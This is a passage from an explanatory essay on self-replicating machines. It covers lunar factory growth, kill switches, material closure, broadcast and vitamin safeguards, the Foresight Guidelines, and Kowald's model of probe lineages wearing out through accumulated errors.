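Space also limits growth. Freitas and Zachary cite a geometrical argument that the number of flat, tightly packed units can grow exponentially only for as many generations as each unit has sides. After that, the inner units have no room to build, and growth continues only around the edge. They reply that a factory could keep corridors open for materials or send seeds to distant sites.

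Even at these rates, factories would grow far more slowly than grey goo. Starting from 100 tons and doubling every year, they would need about 34 years to reach 1.2 × 10^15 kg, which Freitas later estimated as the mass of machines made from the whole biosphere. They would also be visible from the start. The argument about warning times, which is so important for microscopic machines, therefore barely applies to factories.

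According to the study, factories would be comparatively easy to stop. Each copy could carry a counter that ends replication after a set number of generations. A radio signal could also cut a factory's main power supply, because a factory generates its power in one place, whereas an organism releases energy in every cell. The study expressed less confidence about machines of 100 to 10,000 kg. A large population of these might be almost physically impossible to control, and the study suggested designing other machines to hunt them. A fixed output of hunters could be enough if destroying a machine took much less time than building one.

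They also preferred to keep such systems off the Earth. *Realization*, the part of the study on putting the idea into practice, calls autonomous replicators less practical on Earth and "possibly even undesirable", for social and ecological reasons. It adds that the Earth already supports several very large replicating systems, namely industrial societies, in which people and machines together build more machines.

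### Ellery's lunar replicator

Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, has been developing a successor to the NASA factory. His machine would 3D-print its parts from lunar materials. Ellery (2016), in *Are self replicating machines feasible*, explained how self-copying would cut costs. If it costs $2 million to deliver a kilogram to the Moon, a one-tonne seed costs $2 billion to send. Once the seed and its descendants have made 1,000 copies, the delivery cost works out to $2,000 per kilogram of machinery, and after a million copies to $2. A 2024 conference paper, *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration*, proposes a 10-tonne seed that grows to 100 tonnes before it copies itself.

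Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve*, considered how to prevent such machines from multiplying out of control. They assumed that every machine builds two copies per generation for 13 generations and calculated the population as

P = 3^1 + 3^2 + … + 3^13 = 2,391,483

or about 2 million. The number 3 stands for a parent and its two copies, all of which go on to build in the next generation. Each term is therefore already the whole population at that stage, and the sum counts the older machines again and again. Counting every surviving machine once gives 3^13 = 1,594,323, or about 1.6 million. The difference is small compared with the effect of letting parents continue. If each machine stopped after two copies, the thirteenth generation would have only 2^13 = 8,192 members.

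Ellery and Eiben proposed several layers of protection, including control circuits that cannot learn, error-correcting codes for the blueprint, and two kill switches that work by withholding supplies.

The first switch relies on salt. Sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon, so the machines would depend on shipments from Earth. Without salt, they could not make one type of magnet, clear glass, silicone plastics and oils, or several kinds of sensor. They also could not renew the molten electrolyte in which they extract metals from lunar minerals. The second switch relies on tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, which would come from asteroid material mined at a single place near the lunar south pole. Without these, the machines could not make tool steel, another type of magnet or the electron-emitting parts of vacuum tubes. According to Ellery and Eiben, either shortage would stop the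 machines from making motors.

Both switches act on new machines, so a machine already at work could keep running until its parts wore out. Some of the reactions in the design recover salt for reuse, so a stockpile might last for some time. Ellery and Eiben noted that central depots would become bottlenecks as the population grew, and that the salt switch would not work on Mars. The metals switch also works only if the machines find no other deposit, and Dick's factories, with their search teams, might well have found one.

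Ellery and Eiben also considered having one central plant build all the machines. This would be the most drastic safeguard, but the machines would no longer copy themselves or grow exponentially in number. They rejected it as impractical because it gives up most of the benefit of self-replication. Ellery is not convinced that runaway growth is realistic. He told Universe Today, in *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, that replicators could spread like a virus, but only as far as resources allowed.

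### The missing few per cent

Ellery's kill switches are deliberate gaps in closure, the share of its own parts and materials that a replicating system can make for itself. If a factory can make 99 per cent of itself and has to import the rest, it stops growing when the imports stop. A factory like those in "Autofac" needs only raw materials from outside, so nobody can stop it by holding back a shipment. The potential danger of self-copying factories therefore depends heavily on how close they can come to complete closure.

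Freitas and Zachary calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory must process to obtain enough of every element for one kilogram of new factory. The answer was 45 for the NASA design, which uses 18 elements, and 2,984 for a factory with the same mix of 84 elements as US industry. A 100-ton copy would require 4,500 tons of soil in the first case and nearly 300,000 in the second. However, more than 90 per cent of the material was available from 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. The last few per cent require so much more soil that Freitas and Zachary thought it might be cheaper to import them as "vitamin parts".

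The calculation doesn't cover whether the factory can turn the elements into parts. Lunar soil is rich in silicon, for example, but making a computer chip from it is extremely difficult. Every machine that makes a part is itself made of parts, which may require more machines. Freitas and Zachary pointed out that the list of required parts stays finite only if each part adds, on average, fewer than one new part. If each adds 0.9, a list of 1,000 parts grows to 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10,000. If each adds one or more, the list never ends. Earth's industry as a whole makes all its own machines, so a finite list exists, but Freitas and Zachary did not know how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

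Peter Marinko, a Swedish-based metallurgist who has spent his career in industrial process engineering, doubts that anyone has faced this problem squarely. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, was writing about probes that copy themselves from asteroids. Three of his objections concern things that such a probe would struggle to make for itself:

- Refractories, the heat-resistant linings of furnaces. A lining has to be made at high temperature in a furnace, which itself needs a lining.
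- Wire insulation. Nearly all of it on Earth is plastic from the petrochemical industry. Glass fibre, ceramics and mica also insulate, but they are brittle and heavy, and putting them on fine wire takes quite different processes.
- Semiconductors. A modern chip factory may be the most complex thing people have ever built, and it draws on tens of thousands of specialised supplies.

Marinko wrote that the NASA study assumed the factory could make 90 to 96 per cent of itself. He argued that the remaining few per cent are the hardest parts to make: semiconductors, insulation, precision bearings and sensors. In their paper, Freitas and Zachary attribute that range to earlier studies of space factories that were not meant to replicate. The correction helps Marinko's case because it leaves even less evidence for how much of itself a replicating factory could make.

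In *What the Comments Taught Me*, Marinko (2026) accepted some of the solutions his readers offered. One pointed out that certain meteorites contain 3 to 5 per cent organic matter, which could supply carbon for plastics. Marinko agreed that carbon is plentiful, but said the probe would still have to concentrate it without the gravity, water and air that help on Earth. Another reader suggested spinning the factory to replace gravity. Two readers proposed melting metal without a container, using an induction coil to heat it while a magnetic field holds it in mid-air. Marinko conceded that this would work for the nickel-iron found in asteroids, though it would take more energy. But most metal in rock is bound to oxygen, and removing the oxygen requires a hot, enclosed space with a lining. Even the Swedish company Höganäs, which makes iron powder without melting the iron, uses lined furnaces.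 A reader with experience in the industry guessed that refractories for use in space would take a decade or two to develop, which Marinko thought fair. He had no solution for semiconductors.

Ellery's design avoids semiconductors. It uses vacuum tubes, which consist mainly of tungsten, nickel and glass or ceramic, and stores its blueprint in small magnetic rings of the kind used in the Apollo guidance computer. Because tubes are bulky, the machine would print a separate circuit of artificial neurons for each task instead of using a general-purpose computer. Ellery and Eiben report a two-neuron circuit that steers a small robot around obstacles. For insulation, they propose silicone or ceramic. These proposals reasonably answer two of Marinko's three objections, but the silicone requires chlorine from Earth, and running a factory would take a far more complex circuit than the two-neuron one.

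Imports would greatly raise Ellery's costs. If each one-tonne copy needed just 1 per cent of its mass from Earth, those 10 kilograms would cost $20 million to deliver. The machinery could then never cost less than $20,000 per kilogram, far above the figure of $2, however many copies were made.

Some readers proposed ways around the gap. A large factory ship could carry a stock of the parts it cannot make and leave new machines at one star after another. Marinko liked the idea but pointed out that the stock limits the number of copies. A ship with 400 tons of these parts that uses 4 tons per copy can make 100. Another reader suggested starting with crude tools and using them to make better ones, as people did with stone, bronze and steel. A factory that grew by 1 per cent a day would double in about 70 days. Marinko took this suggestion seriously and linked it to Ellery's work, but replied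 that people made this progress on a planet with rich ores, water and air, and that nobody has worked out what each step would require of a machine without them.

Two readers pointed out that life copies itself without a factory. Marinko answered that cells do not need to meet an exact specification. They tolerate many errors, most of their offspring die, and selection keeps the ones that work. A machine that has to build precise parts on schedule cannot work this way. He added that building a machine that copies itself as loosely as life does would amount to seeding a new biosphere, and its makers could no longer predict what it would become.

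Marinko's objections are strongest for a probe alone at an asteroid. They are weaker for a lunar factory, which has some gravity and can receive supplies. They are much weaker on Earth, where "Autofac" takes place, because ores, water, air and a complete industrial economy are already here. A self-copying industry is therefore most plausible on Earth, where it would also do the most harm. For now, though, industry cannot run or rebuild itself without millions of human workers, who could stop it.

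### What machines can build so far

No machine yet builds a complete copy of itself from raw materials, but industrial robots have helped to build other robots for decades. In 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc announced a factory where robots would make robots, though it would still rely on outside suppliers and about 100 human supervisors. Freitas and Zachary also mention simple devices from the 1950s that could replicate only in highly specialised surroundings.

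Ellery's group has printed an electric motor, which he considers a major step towards printing whole robots on the Moon. When he and Eiben wrote their paper, the group had not yet managed to print a vacuum tube. Ellery was nevertheless optimistic, and titled his 2022 paper *Self-replicating probes are imminent*.

Some recent robots can grow by adding parts from other robots. Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025), in *Robot metabolism*, built theirs from Truss Links, which Columbia Engineering describes as bar-shaped modules with magnetic connectors, inspired by a construction toy. Each module can lengthen and shorten, and several can join to form larger robots. In one demonstration, a tetrahedral robot picked up an extra link and used it as a walking stick, after which it moved downhill over 66 per cent faster, according to Tech Briefs' *Robots That Eat Robots*. *Robots Have Worked up an Appetite*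 reports that the rules of robot metabolism forbid active help from people or other outside systems and require new abilities to come from parts of existing robots.

Robots built from Truss Links can grow, repair themselves and reuse parts, but they do not make the links, which contain the motors and electronics. Von Neumann had warned that anyone can make self-replication trivial by starting with sufficiently complicated parts. The NASA team's example was a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. Truss Links are a much more serious achievement, but a population of these robots could grow only until it ran out of links. It could take apart other robots of the same kind, but it could not make new links from the material around it.

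Marinko has begun a paper study, Project Hephaistos, to find out what a full replicator would require. He plans to follow each material through every process in an imaginary probe and to publish a list, with weights, of the components the probe cannot make itself.

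## The view that machines can be built so that they cannot run wild or evolve

Drexler, who gave grey goo its name, later said that nobody needs to build it. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix, director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that molecular manufacturing could grow exponentially without any machine that could operate and copy itself in the wild. Other nanotechnology writers looked for ways to stop self-copying machines from evolving.

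### Tools that make tools

Phoenix and Drexler distinguished a self-replicator from an "autoproductive" system, which can produce a duplicate of itself if somebody else directs and supplies it. In their example, a blacksmith can use a hammer, tongs and an anvil to forge another set, and two smiths can then forge two more. The tools would never multiply on their own, because the smiths provide the design, the iron and the labour.

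Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, defined an autonomous replicator more formally as a device that contains the machinery to build another like itself, the instructions for doing so, and the mechanism that interprets those instructions. A machine that lacks any one of these is not an autonomous replicator, even if it multiplies quickly under outside control.

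Freitas and Merkle describe a process called exponential assembly, in which tiny robotic arms on two surfaces could multiply very fast by building more arms, doubling in number until the surfaces are full. But the arms need ready-made parts, power and control signals from outside, and they stop if any of these is cut off.

To live in the wild, such a machine would also need the features that grey goo requires, such as mobility, a complete blueprint and a metabolism. These would not help a factory, because its machines can stay in one place while materials come to them, one computer can hold the plans for all of them, and suppliers can deliver purified chemicals. Each extra feature would take up space and add parts to copy, so the machine would take longer to replicate. Freitas and Merkle similarly argue that a medical robot that leaves the factory ready to inject can be simpler, smaller and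 more efficient than one that also has to copy itself inside the patient.

The factory Drexler had in mind would fit on a desk. Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) explains that its smallest machines would make tiny blocks, and larger machines would join these into bigger and bigger parts. A machine taken out of the factory would be as useless as an unplugged light bulb. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler regretted not describing molecular manufacturing this way sooner. People might then have pictured something with a fan and small rubber feet, about as mobile as a desktop printer, instead of swarms of "nanobugs".

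Phoenix and Drexler concluded that a runaway replicator would have to be built deliberately. Physical law does not forbid one, but building it would take difficult engineering that manufacturers have no incentive to do. They wanted governments to prohibit anything that resembles a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine. They were more worried about weapons that do not replicate, which would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment.

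### Removing the blueprint

Freitas and Merkle call a replicator inherently safe if its design prevents it from evolving or surviving mutation, and it neither consumes living things nor competes with them for resources. They recommend two main safeguards, one for control and one for materials.

The safeguard for keeping the machines under control is the broadcast architecture. A central computer holds the plans and sends instructions to many simple constructors, which carry out each step as its instruction arrives. In 1992 Drexler proposed sending the instructions as changes in pressure. Freitas and Merkle note that the constructors can be smaller because they need no store of plans and hardly any machinery to interpret them. Operators can also switch the constructors quickly to a new product.

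A constructor that misreads an instruction may build a copy with a crooked arm, but the next constructor follows the central plans, which still specify a straight arm. Machines may therefore differ from one another, but they cannot inherit blueprint errors because they do not carry their own blueprints.

The broadcast architecture also avoids the problem in "Autofac", where the owners could not instruct their factories to stop. Its machines need instructions to keep working, so they stop when they receive none.

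Freitas and Merkle compare the constructors to ribosomes, which build proteins according to messages from the cell's nucleus. Cells evolve because a dividing cell copies its DNA as well as its ribosomes. A broadcast system cannot evolve in this way as long as its constructors cannot copy the central computer and its plans. Freitas and Merkle think such a system is most clearly safe when that computer is large and under direct human control.

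In a passage that the Foresight Institute reproduces, George Friedman applied the idea to space. Engineers on Earth would keep the blueprint for every self-replicating system in the solar system and transmit instructions as needed. The machines would carry no inheritable mutations.

### Removing the habitat

The second safeguard is the vitamin architecture, which makes machines depend on a part, substance or form of energy that they cannot obtain outside the factory. The vitamin parts in NASA's lunar factory were those too hard to make on the Moon, but designers can also create this dependence deliberately. The Foresight Institute's guidelines for nanotechnology, which Freitas and Merkle helped to draft, suggest an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that exists in no natural environment. Ellery's salt switch is weaker in this respect because salt occurs in nature.

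If machines depend on vitamins, the parts they cannot make themselves, an escaped lineage would stop copying when its supply ran out. It would have only the few generations before then in which to evolve. Vitamins do not prevent mutation, however, and variants could still compete inside the factory.

Freitas and Merkle also propose that machines take their carbon from simple hydrocarbons such as acetylene or butane, so that they do not compete with living things for it. This protects the biosphere but does not in itself create a vitamin dependence, since natural gas contains butane.

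### Making every blueprint error fatal

For any machine that has to carry its own blueprint, the Foresight Institute's guidelines recommend encrypting the blueprint so that any copying error randomizes it. In an unencrypted blueprint, one wrong bit might make a strut slightly longer and leave everything else unchanged, and selection can work on such small changes. If every bit of the decrypted blueprint depends on every bit of the stored one, a single wrong bit scrambles the whole blueprint.

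Take a blueprint of a million bits. There are 2^1,000,000, or about 10^301,030, texts of this length. Even if 10^100,000 of them described a working replicator, the chance that a scrambled text would be among them is

10^100,000 ÷ 10^301,030 = 10^-201,030

so the error almost certainly produces a dead copy. Ordinary encryption is not always enough. In some common methods, one wrong bit in the stored text causes only one wrong bit in the decrypted text, and small changes could then accumulate as before. The designer has to choose a method that mixes the whole blueprint together.

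A simpler protection is a checksum, a short number that a machine calculates from the whole blueprint. Freitas and Merkle suggest using it as an activation key. If the number is wrong, construction stops, or the new machine marks itself for disposal or destroys itself.

Neither method stops identical copies from multiplying out of control. If errors kill half of all new machines, but the parents and the other half keep copying, the population still grows by 50 per cent in each replication time. One machine then becomes a billion in about 51 replication times, instead of 30 without errors. Encryption can therefore prevent evolution without preventing grey goo, which is why the guidelines combine it with dependence on broadcasts or vitamins.

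Freitas and Merkle would also leave out features that help living things evolve. Their machines would not learn from their surroundings, lengthen their blueprints or exchange parts of them. In 1989 Merkle had already advised against letting artificial replicators reproduce sexually, because mixing blueprints is a major source of new variants.

They also advise against following von Neumann too closely. Freitas and Merkle argue that a safe replicator can be simpler than his, because it does not need a constructor that can follow any description. Von Neumann also preferred a blueprint that lists the steps of construction to one that describes the finished parts. A change to an early step can alter everything that follows, while a change to a late step may only make a fine adjustment. This gives evolution both large and small changes to work with, so Freitas and Merkle would describe the finished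 parts instead. (Drexler expected mechanical replicators to be too brittle to evolve unless somebody designed them to.)

### What happens when a safeguard fails

Freitas and Merkle believe that designers can make the risk of malfunction as low as they like by adding more safeguards. In a population of machines that copy themselves, however, the consequences of a malfunction also depend on whether selection favours the machines that have it.

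A copying error could defeat the termination date, one of the safeguards in the guidelines. Suppose that all machines are due to stop copying 30 replication times after the first one starts, and that their blueprints are not encrypted. In one of every ten million new copies, a blueprint error disables the termination date and does no other harm. This rate is only an assumption. When the date arrives, the population is about a billion, and only the roughly 1,600 machines that carry the error continue copying. After about 19 more doublings, there are again a billion machines, none of which has a working termination date. The error gave no advantage before the date, but afterwards it determined whether a machine could copy itself, which is far stronger selection than an advantage of 5 per cent.

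A second, independent safeguard with the same failure rate would help greatly. After 30 doublings, the expected number of machines that have lost both is about 0.0025. But it rises to about 4.5 after 40 doublings, because the population is a thousand times larger. Most of these machines come from lineages that lost the two safeguards in different generations, since a machine that has lost one still copies normally and any of its descendants can lose the other.

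Two safeguards protect much better if a machine cannot work with only one of them, because both would then have to fail in the same copy. The expected number of such copies after 40 doublings would be only about 0.2.

*Approaches to limiting self-replication* (Sitaker, 2016) proposes making the smallest self-replicating unit as large as a metre across. The same volume of machinery would then contain about a quadrillion times fewer units than if the units were cell-sized, so there would be far fewer opportunities for something to go wrong.

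Some safeguards are much harder to lose than a termination date. To become independent, a broadcast machine would have to acquire a complete blueprint, a memory to hold it, a mechanism to interpret it and another to copy it. Any one of these would be useless without the others and would make the machine slower to build, so selection would work against the intermediate stages. A broken receiver would leave the machine idle rather than independent.

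Encryption is also difficult to lose by accident, because a lineage would need both an unencrypted blueprint and a reader that skips decryption. A machine with only one of these could not use its blueprint. Encryption also protects the other safeguards, because a blueprint error that might otherwise have disabled a termination date instead ruins the entire blueprint.

A checksum is more vulnerable, because a manufacturing error might damage the checker so that it approves every blueprint. A machine with this fault could then produce a copy whose blueprint lacks a checker, and that copy's descendants could all vary. They might also copy themselves slightly faster, because they would skip the check.

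The risk with a vitamin depends on what it does. If dozens of unrelated parts require it, a lineage would have to replace them all before it could survive outside the factory. If it has one function that a natural material can perform nearly as well, a single change might be enough. Selection could begin inside the factory, because whenever the vitamin ran short, a variant that needed less of it could continue copying after the others had stopped.

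### Inheritance without a blueprint

Even a broadcast system may allow some inheritance. Freitas and Merkle quote a warning from Phoenix that a construction error in a robot arm might make the same error more likely in the arms it builds. Yudkowsky compared this to prions, misfolded proteins that spread their shape to other proteins without any change in DNA. A defect in a lever arm might leave it working but reappear in every arm it helps make. Perfect central plans would not prevent this, because the error passes directly from one tool to the next.

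If the defect also happened to speed up copying, all three of Lewontin's conditions would hold. But this kind of inheritance is limited, since a bent arm may pass on its bend but cannot pass on the design of a digestive system. A factory could also stop the bend from being passed on by measuring new arms against an outside standard or by making them all with one set of master tools, neither of which a machine in the wild would have.

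Yudkowsky wanted designers to check in advance whether any probable single error would produce another working design. This check is easier for a small constructor than for a machine that carries everything it needs to operate independently. This is another advantage of the factories that Phoenix and Drexler proposed.

### Whether everyone would use safe designs

The engineering case shows that safe designs are possible and would often be more efficient, but it cannot show that everyone will choose them. Freitas and Merkle concede that somebody may build dangerous replicators even if they are undesirable, inefficient and unnecessary.

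Drexler's argument about incentives applies best to manufacturers. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Freitas and Merkle quote, agreed that grey goo has essentially no commercial or military value, but thought criminals might use it for blackmail and worried about irresponsible hobbyists. People write and release computer viruses even though they gain little from them, and the Center doubted that society could tolerate amateurs releasing many modified versions of a replicator. These modifications would also introduce variation, however accurately the replicators copied themselves.

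Jacobstein likewise accepted that a determined and sophisticated adversary could get around most built-in controls. He feared that a ban with 99.99 per cent compliance would leave development to the remaining 0.01 per cent. He proposed adding monitoring and an artificial "immune system" that could detect and disable hostile machines, but acknowledged that attackers might turn this system against itself, as in an autoimmune disease. Safety would then depend on the quality of the defences as well as on safe design, as it does in Freitas's analysis of ecophagy.

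Legitimate builders may also want machines to be more independent where a factory has no supplier. Radio instructions reach the Moon in little more than a second but take over four years to reach even the nearest star. A probe that copies itself there would need its own blueprint and have to use local materials. The efficiency argument, though strong for a factory on Earth, is therefore weak for an interstellar probe.

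Freitas and Merkle support their optimism by pointing out that people have long managed living replicators, from crops and yeast to the engineered bacteria that have produced human insulin since 1982. There have also been failures, and Sitaker mentions cane toads in Australia, rats in cities and toxic algal blooms. A machine that depends on its factory is comparable to bacteria in an industrial tank, but a free-living replicator would be more like cane toads.

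Sitaker suggests two further safeguards that would keep people involved. A person could carry out one essential step by hand, such as filling a hopper with raw material. Or engineers could design two types of machine, each able to build only the other. Owners of either type could make as many of the other as they wanted, but exponential growth would require both types, both sets of plans and all the materials at once. Like the other safe designs, these safeguards work only if the builder wants them to.

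### The Foresight Guidelines

The Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing began work on the guidelines at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Drexler and Merkle were among the participants. They modeled the guidelines on the rules that biologists had adopted for recombinant DNA research, which privately funded laboratories followed voluntarily.

The group was still debating whether the text was ready for wide publication when Joy's warning about self-replicating technologies appeared in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy joined a discussion of the draft the following month and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. The Foresight Institute published version 3.7 in June. That version stated that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment", but it only discouraged evolution within manufacturing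 systems. It did not endorse any treaty.

Zyvex, which employed both Freitas and Merkle, was the first company to support the guidelines. Its president, James Von Ehr, wanted grant-making agencies to require everyone they funded to pledge to follow them. Dyson thought the guidelines might be a little too cautious, but noted that their authors could relax them later, as biologists had done with the DNA rules.

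Jacobstein rewrote version 4 as scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments could rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. He also added a guideline based on Phoenix and Drexler's paper. In 2006 he wrote that explicit discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had made acceptance difficult. The sixth version, a draft from April of that year, still described legal enforcement as something for the future.

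### The study in the 2003 nanotechnology act

The guidelines came closest to official influence in the US Congress. The House Science Committee's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003) records a hearing on 9 April 2003 about a nanotechnology bill, H.R. 766, at which the inventor Ray Kurzweil testified. Freitas and Merkle say that Kurzweil and Christine Peterson, Foresight's president, later advised on the wording of amendments, one of which drew on the guidelines. The bill, which the House passed on 7 May, called for a study of whether safe nanotechnology required standards or strategies in areas including self-replicating machines, their release into nature, encryption and defensive technologies.

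The U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) ordered both studies, although Freitas and Merkle wrote that the final law kept only the one on molecular self-assembly, the process in which molecules arrange themselves into larger structures. Congress kept the passage on self-replicating machines, but changed "safe" nanotechnology to "responsible development" and dropped an item on the distribution of molecular manufacturing.

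Both tasks went to the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. Its report *A Matter of Size* (2006) reproduces the act's full list of topics, including self-replicating machines. But the committee wrote that its analysis of responsible development focused on current research into environmental, health and safety effects. It discussed, for example, experiments in which carbon nanotubes harmed the lungs of mice and rats. These were pressing questions about materials already in production, but they have little to do with whether a machine could escape or evolve.

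The National Research Council committee went beyond its instructions on self-assembly and considered whether factories could build complex products with molecular precision. It found the proposals difficult to evaluate because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated in experiments. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, efficiency or error rates such factories might achieve, and recommended funding researchers who could link their theories to experiments.

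## The view that errors wear a lineage out

A lineage of machines might die out even without a safeguard. If each machine builds copies slightly worse than itself, the newest ones will eventually be unable to build anything. Kowald expects this to happen to probes that copy themselves at one star after another. He took the idea from research on ageing.

### Mistakes that cause more mistakes

A cell inherits genes and also the working ribosomes it needs to make proteins. In *The Maintenance of the Accuracy of Protein Synthesis*, Orgel (1963) saw that errors could pass between generations through the ribosomes. Older ribosomes make the proteins that go into new ones, so mistakes in those proteins can make the new ribosomes less accurate. Orgel suggested that cells age because such mistakes multiply until protein production fails.

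Whether mistakes multiply depends on how many new ones each old one causes. As a simplified example, suppose that flawless machinery makes 1 mistake in 10,000 steps, and that every mistake in the machinery causes f further mistakes in the next generation. If e(n) is the number of mistakes per 10,000 steps in generation n, then

e(n+1) = 1 + f × e(n)

With f = 0.5, the number rises from 1 to 1.5, then to 1.75, and settles at 2. With f = 1.5, it passes 100 in the tenth generation and 6,600 in the twentieth, though the machinery would stop working long before that.

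Orgel corrected his original argument in *The maintenance of the accuracy of protein synthesis* (1970). Kowald summarises more detailed models by Hoffmann (1974) and by Kirkwood and Holliday (1975). These models have the same two outcomes as the simple rule, depending on whether accuracy is above or below a critical value.

According to Bedian's *The Possible Role of Assignment Catalysts* (1982), a system capable of accurate production can still end up stable but full of errors if it starts in a bad state. Bedian's own model, of the origin of the genetic code, helps to explain why accuracy is so critical. A protein works only if every critical place in it is correct, so the probabilities of getting each place right multiply. In an example with 12 critical places, machinery that gets each one right 99 per cent of the time makes 89 per cent of its proteins correctly. At 90 per cent accuracy,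 it makes only 28 per cent correctly.

Cells can make many mistakes without collapsing. *Premature aging in mice with error-prone protein synthesis* gives an average error rate of 1 in 10,000 for ribosomes, compared with 1 in 100 million for copying DNA. Single-celled organisms often copy their whole genome perfectly, but according to *Evolution of Robustness to Protein Mistranslation by Accelerated Protein Turnover*, no cell ever makes a perfect set of proteins. Cells break down most of the faulty proteins. Certain antibiotics that make ribosomes less accurate kill bacteria, as one would expect if a cell can survive only a limited number of errors.

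Orgel's theory has not done well as an explanation of ageing. Warner, in *Theories of Biological Aging*, writes that researchers have largely discarded it for lack of evidence, and that old proteins seem to differ from young ones mainly in how they fold. *Translational fidelity and longevity are genetically linked* likewise reports that many experiments have failed to find an increase in faulty proteins in old cells. The review *Proteostasis and ageing dissidence*, however, describes protein production as increasingly error-prone with age. This dispute is about individual bodies, but self-copying machines are more like lineages of cells, which have lasted for billions of years with ribosomes that make regular mistakes.

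### Kowald's model

Kowald wanted to explain why nobody has found an alien probe in the solar system. Self-copying probes could in theory reach every star in the galaxy within a few million years, and he considered a large asteroid an ideal place for a probe to stop and copy itself. But NASA's Dawn spacecraft had visited Ceres and Vesta, the two largest objects in the asteroid belt, and found no sign of a probe.

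Kowald proposes that lineages of probes wear out before they reach us. Each probe's tools build the next probe's tools, as ribosomes build ribosomes, and small flaws accumulate. He stresses that the blueprint stays intact and that the decline happens "without a single bit being changed" in the probe's computers.

Too little is known about self-copying machines for a realistic model, so Kowald offered what he called a toy model. It has two formulas:

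S(n) = q^n

T(n) = k ÷ (S(n) − S_d)

S(n) is how well a probe of generation n functions, where 1 is perfect. The number q is the share of its function that each generation passes on to the next. T(n) is the replication time, which lengthens as S(n) falls towards S_d, the level at which copying becomes impossible. The constant k sets the overall speed.

Kowald chose q = 0.95, so that each generation loses 5 per cent of its parent's function, and S_d = 0.1. With k = 425, the first generation takes 425 ÷ (0.95 − 0.1) = 500 years to copy itself. Copying stops when q^n falls to S_d, which happens at

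n = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.95) ≈ 44.9

or about 45 generations. Most of the slowdown comes near the end:

| Generation | Function remaining | Years to build a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 500 |
| 10 | 60% | 850 |
| 20 | 36% | 1,640 |
| 30 | 21% | 3,710 |
| 40 | 13% | 14,900 |
| 44 | 10.5% | 91,000 |
| 45 | 9.9% | copying impossible |

Kowald assumed that stars are 5 light years apart and that probes travel at 1 per cent of the speed of light, so each journey takes another 500 years. The probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years, but need another 114,000 for the next 100. Their expansion slows towards a limit of 225 light years, in a galaxy roughly 100,000 light years across. Probes that did not decline would cover the same 225 light years in 45,000 years. If only whole generations count, the last probes arrive 220 light years from home after about 324,000 years and cannot copy themselves.

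In the model, every value of q below 1 eventually leads to collapse, so the model doesn't test whether a lineage would collapse. Kowald acknowledged this. He meant the model to illustrate what happens to probes already below the critical accuracy, and he accepted that engineers could in principle build probes above it.

The model also leaves out the feedback that worried Orgel. A badly worn probe loses the same 5 per cent as a nearly perfect one. If worse machines made worse copies, the percentage lost would rise with each generation and the lineage would end sooner. The figure of 225 light years therefore depends entirely on numbers that Kowald picked for illustration.

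### Why designers might accept the decline

Kowald's argument about the real galaxy is economic. He expected self-copying probes to develop gradually from mining machines. Once a machine can build telescopes and power stations at another star, it needs little more than extra blueprints to build a copy of itself. The first few generations would be useful for science and as an early warning system. Later ones would be worth less, because distant stars pose less of a military threat and each new star adds less to what is already known.

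Results from the probes would also take too long to arrive. Long-lived animals such as whales and tortoises reach 100 to 200 years, and Kowald estimated that people who did not age would live about 1,000 years on average before an accident or disease killed them. He took a few thousand years as the upper limit on lifespan for any intelligent species. Even without errors, probes would need 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light years away. He concluded that nobody would pay for probes that can copy themselves forever.

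Designers would instead want fast copying. If a probe's workshops are too inaccurate, they work inefficiently or produce nothing that works. If they are extremely accurate, they reject many parts and need more checks and more elaborate machines, all of which takes time. The accuracy that gives the shortest replication time is somewhere in between. Kowald argued that it is below the critical accuracy, and that designers would choose a value between the two, depending on how far they wanted the probes to go.

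Biology supports part of this argument. Ribosomes can reduce errors by adding steps at which they reject wrong building blocks, but each step takes time. *Many Will Enter, Few Will Win* (2025) cites measurements showing that ribosomes work at nearly their best possible speed, and that this raises their error rate about tenfold. Yet even at this speed, cells, the only kind of self-copying system anyone has measured, do not suffer an error catastrophe. Kowald drew his curve for probes without data, and his paper does not show that their fastest setting would take them past the error threshold.

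His explanation also has to hold for every civilisation. He thought it would, because all living things have limited lifespans and resources. But creatures with short lives might still disagree about how much the distant future matters, and one civilisation that built more accurate probes would be enough to fill the galaxy. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, notes that other astronomers call explanations of this kind the "monocultural fallacy", because they require everyone to make the same choice. In Kipping's own model, which extends the problem to other galaxies, expansions at a tenth of the speed of light would have reached half the universe by now if they began more often than about once per million galaxies.

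### Differences between copies

In Kowald's model, all probes of the same generation are equally worn, so selection has nothing to act on. Real workshops would turn out some copies that were better than others. Suppose each probe builds five copies and 30 per cent of them are as good as their parent. The number of undamaged probes then grows by a factor of 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 per generation, even though most copies are worse. (Eigen's error threshold is a similar limit for errors in the blueprint.)

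Building more copies helps if the flaws are random, such as an occasional bad weld. A copy may even be better than its parent, because the blueprint still describes the part correctly. More copies don't help if the parent has a worn instrument that spoils every part it measures, because every copy will have the same flaw.

Small differences in accuracy have large effects on how long a lineage lasts. With q = 0.99 instead of 0.95, the formula gives

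n = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 229

generations, and the probes would get about 1,145 light years from home. To cross the whole galaxy in steps of 5 light years, a lineage would need 20,000 generations and could lose no more than about 0.01 per cent of its function in each.

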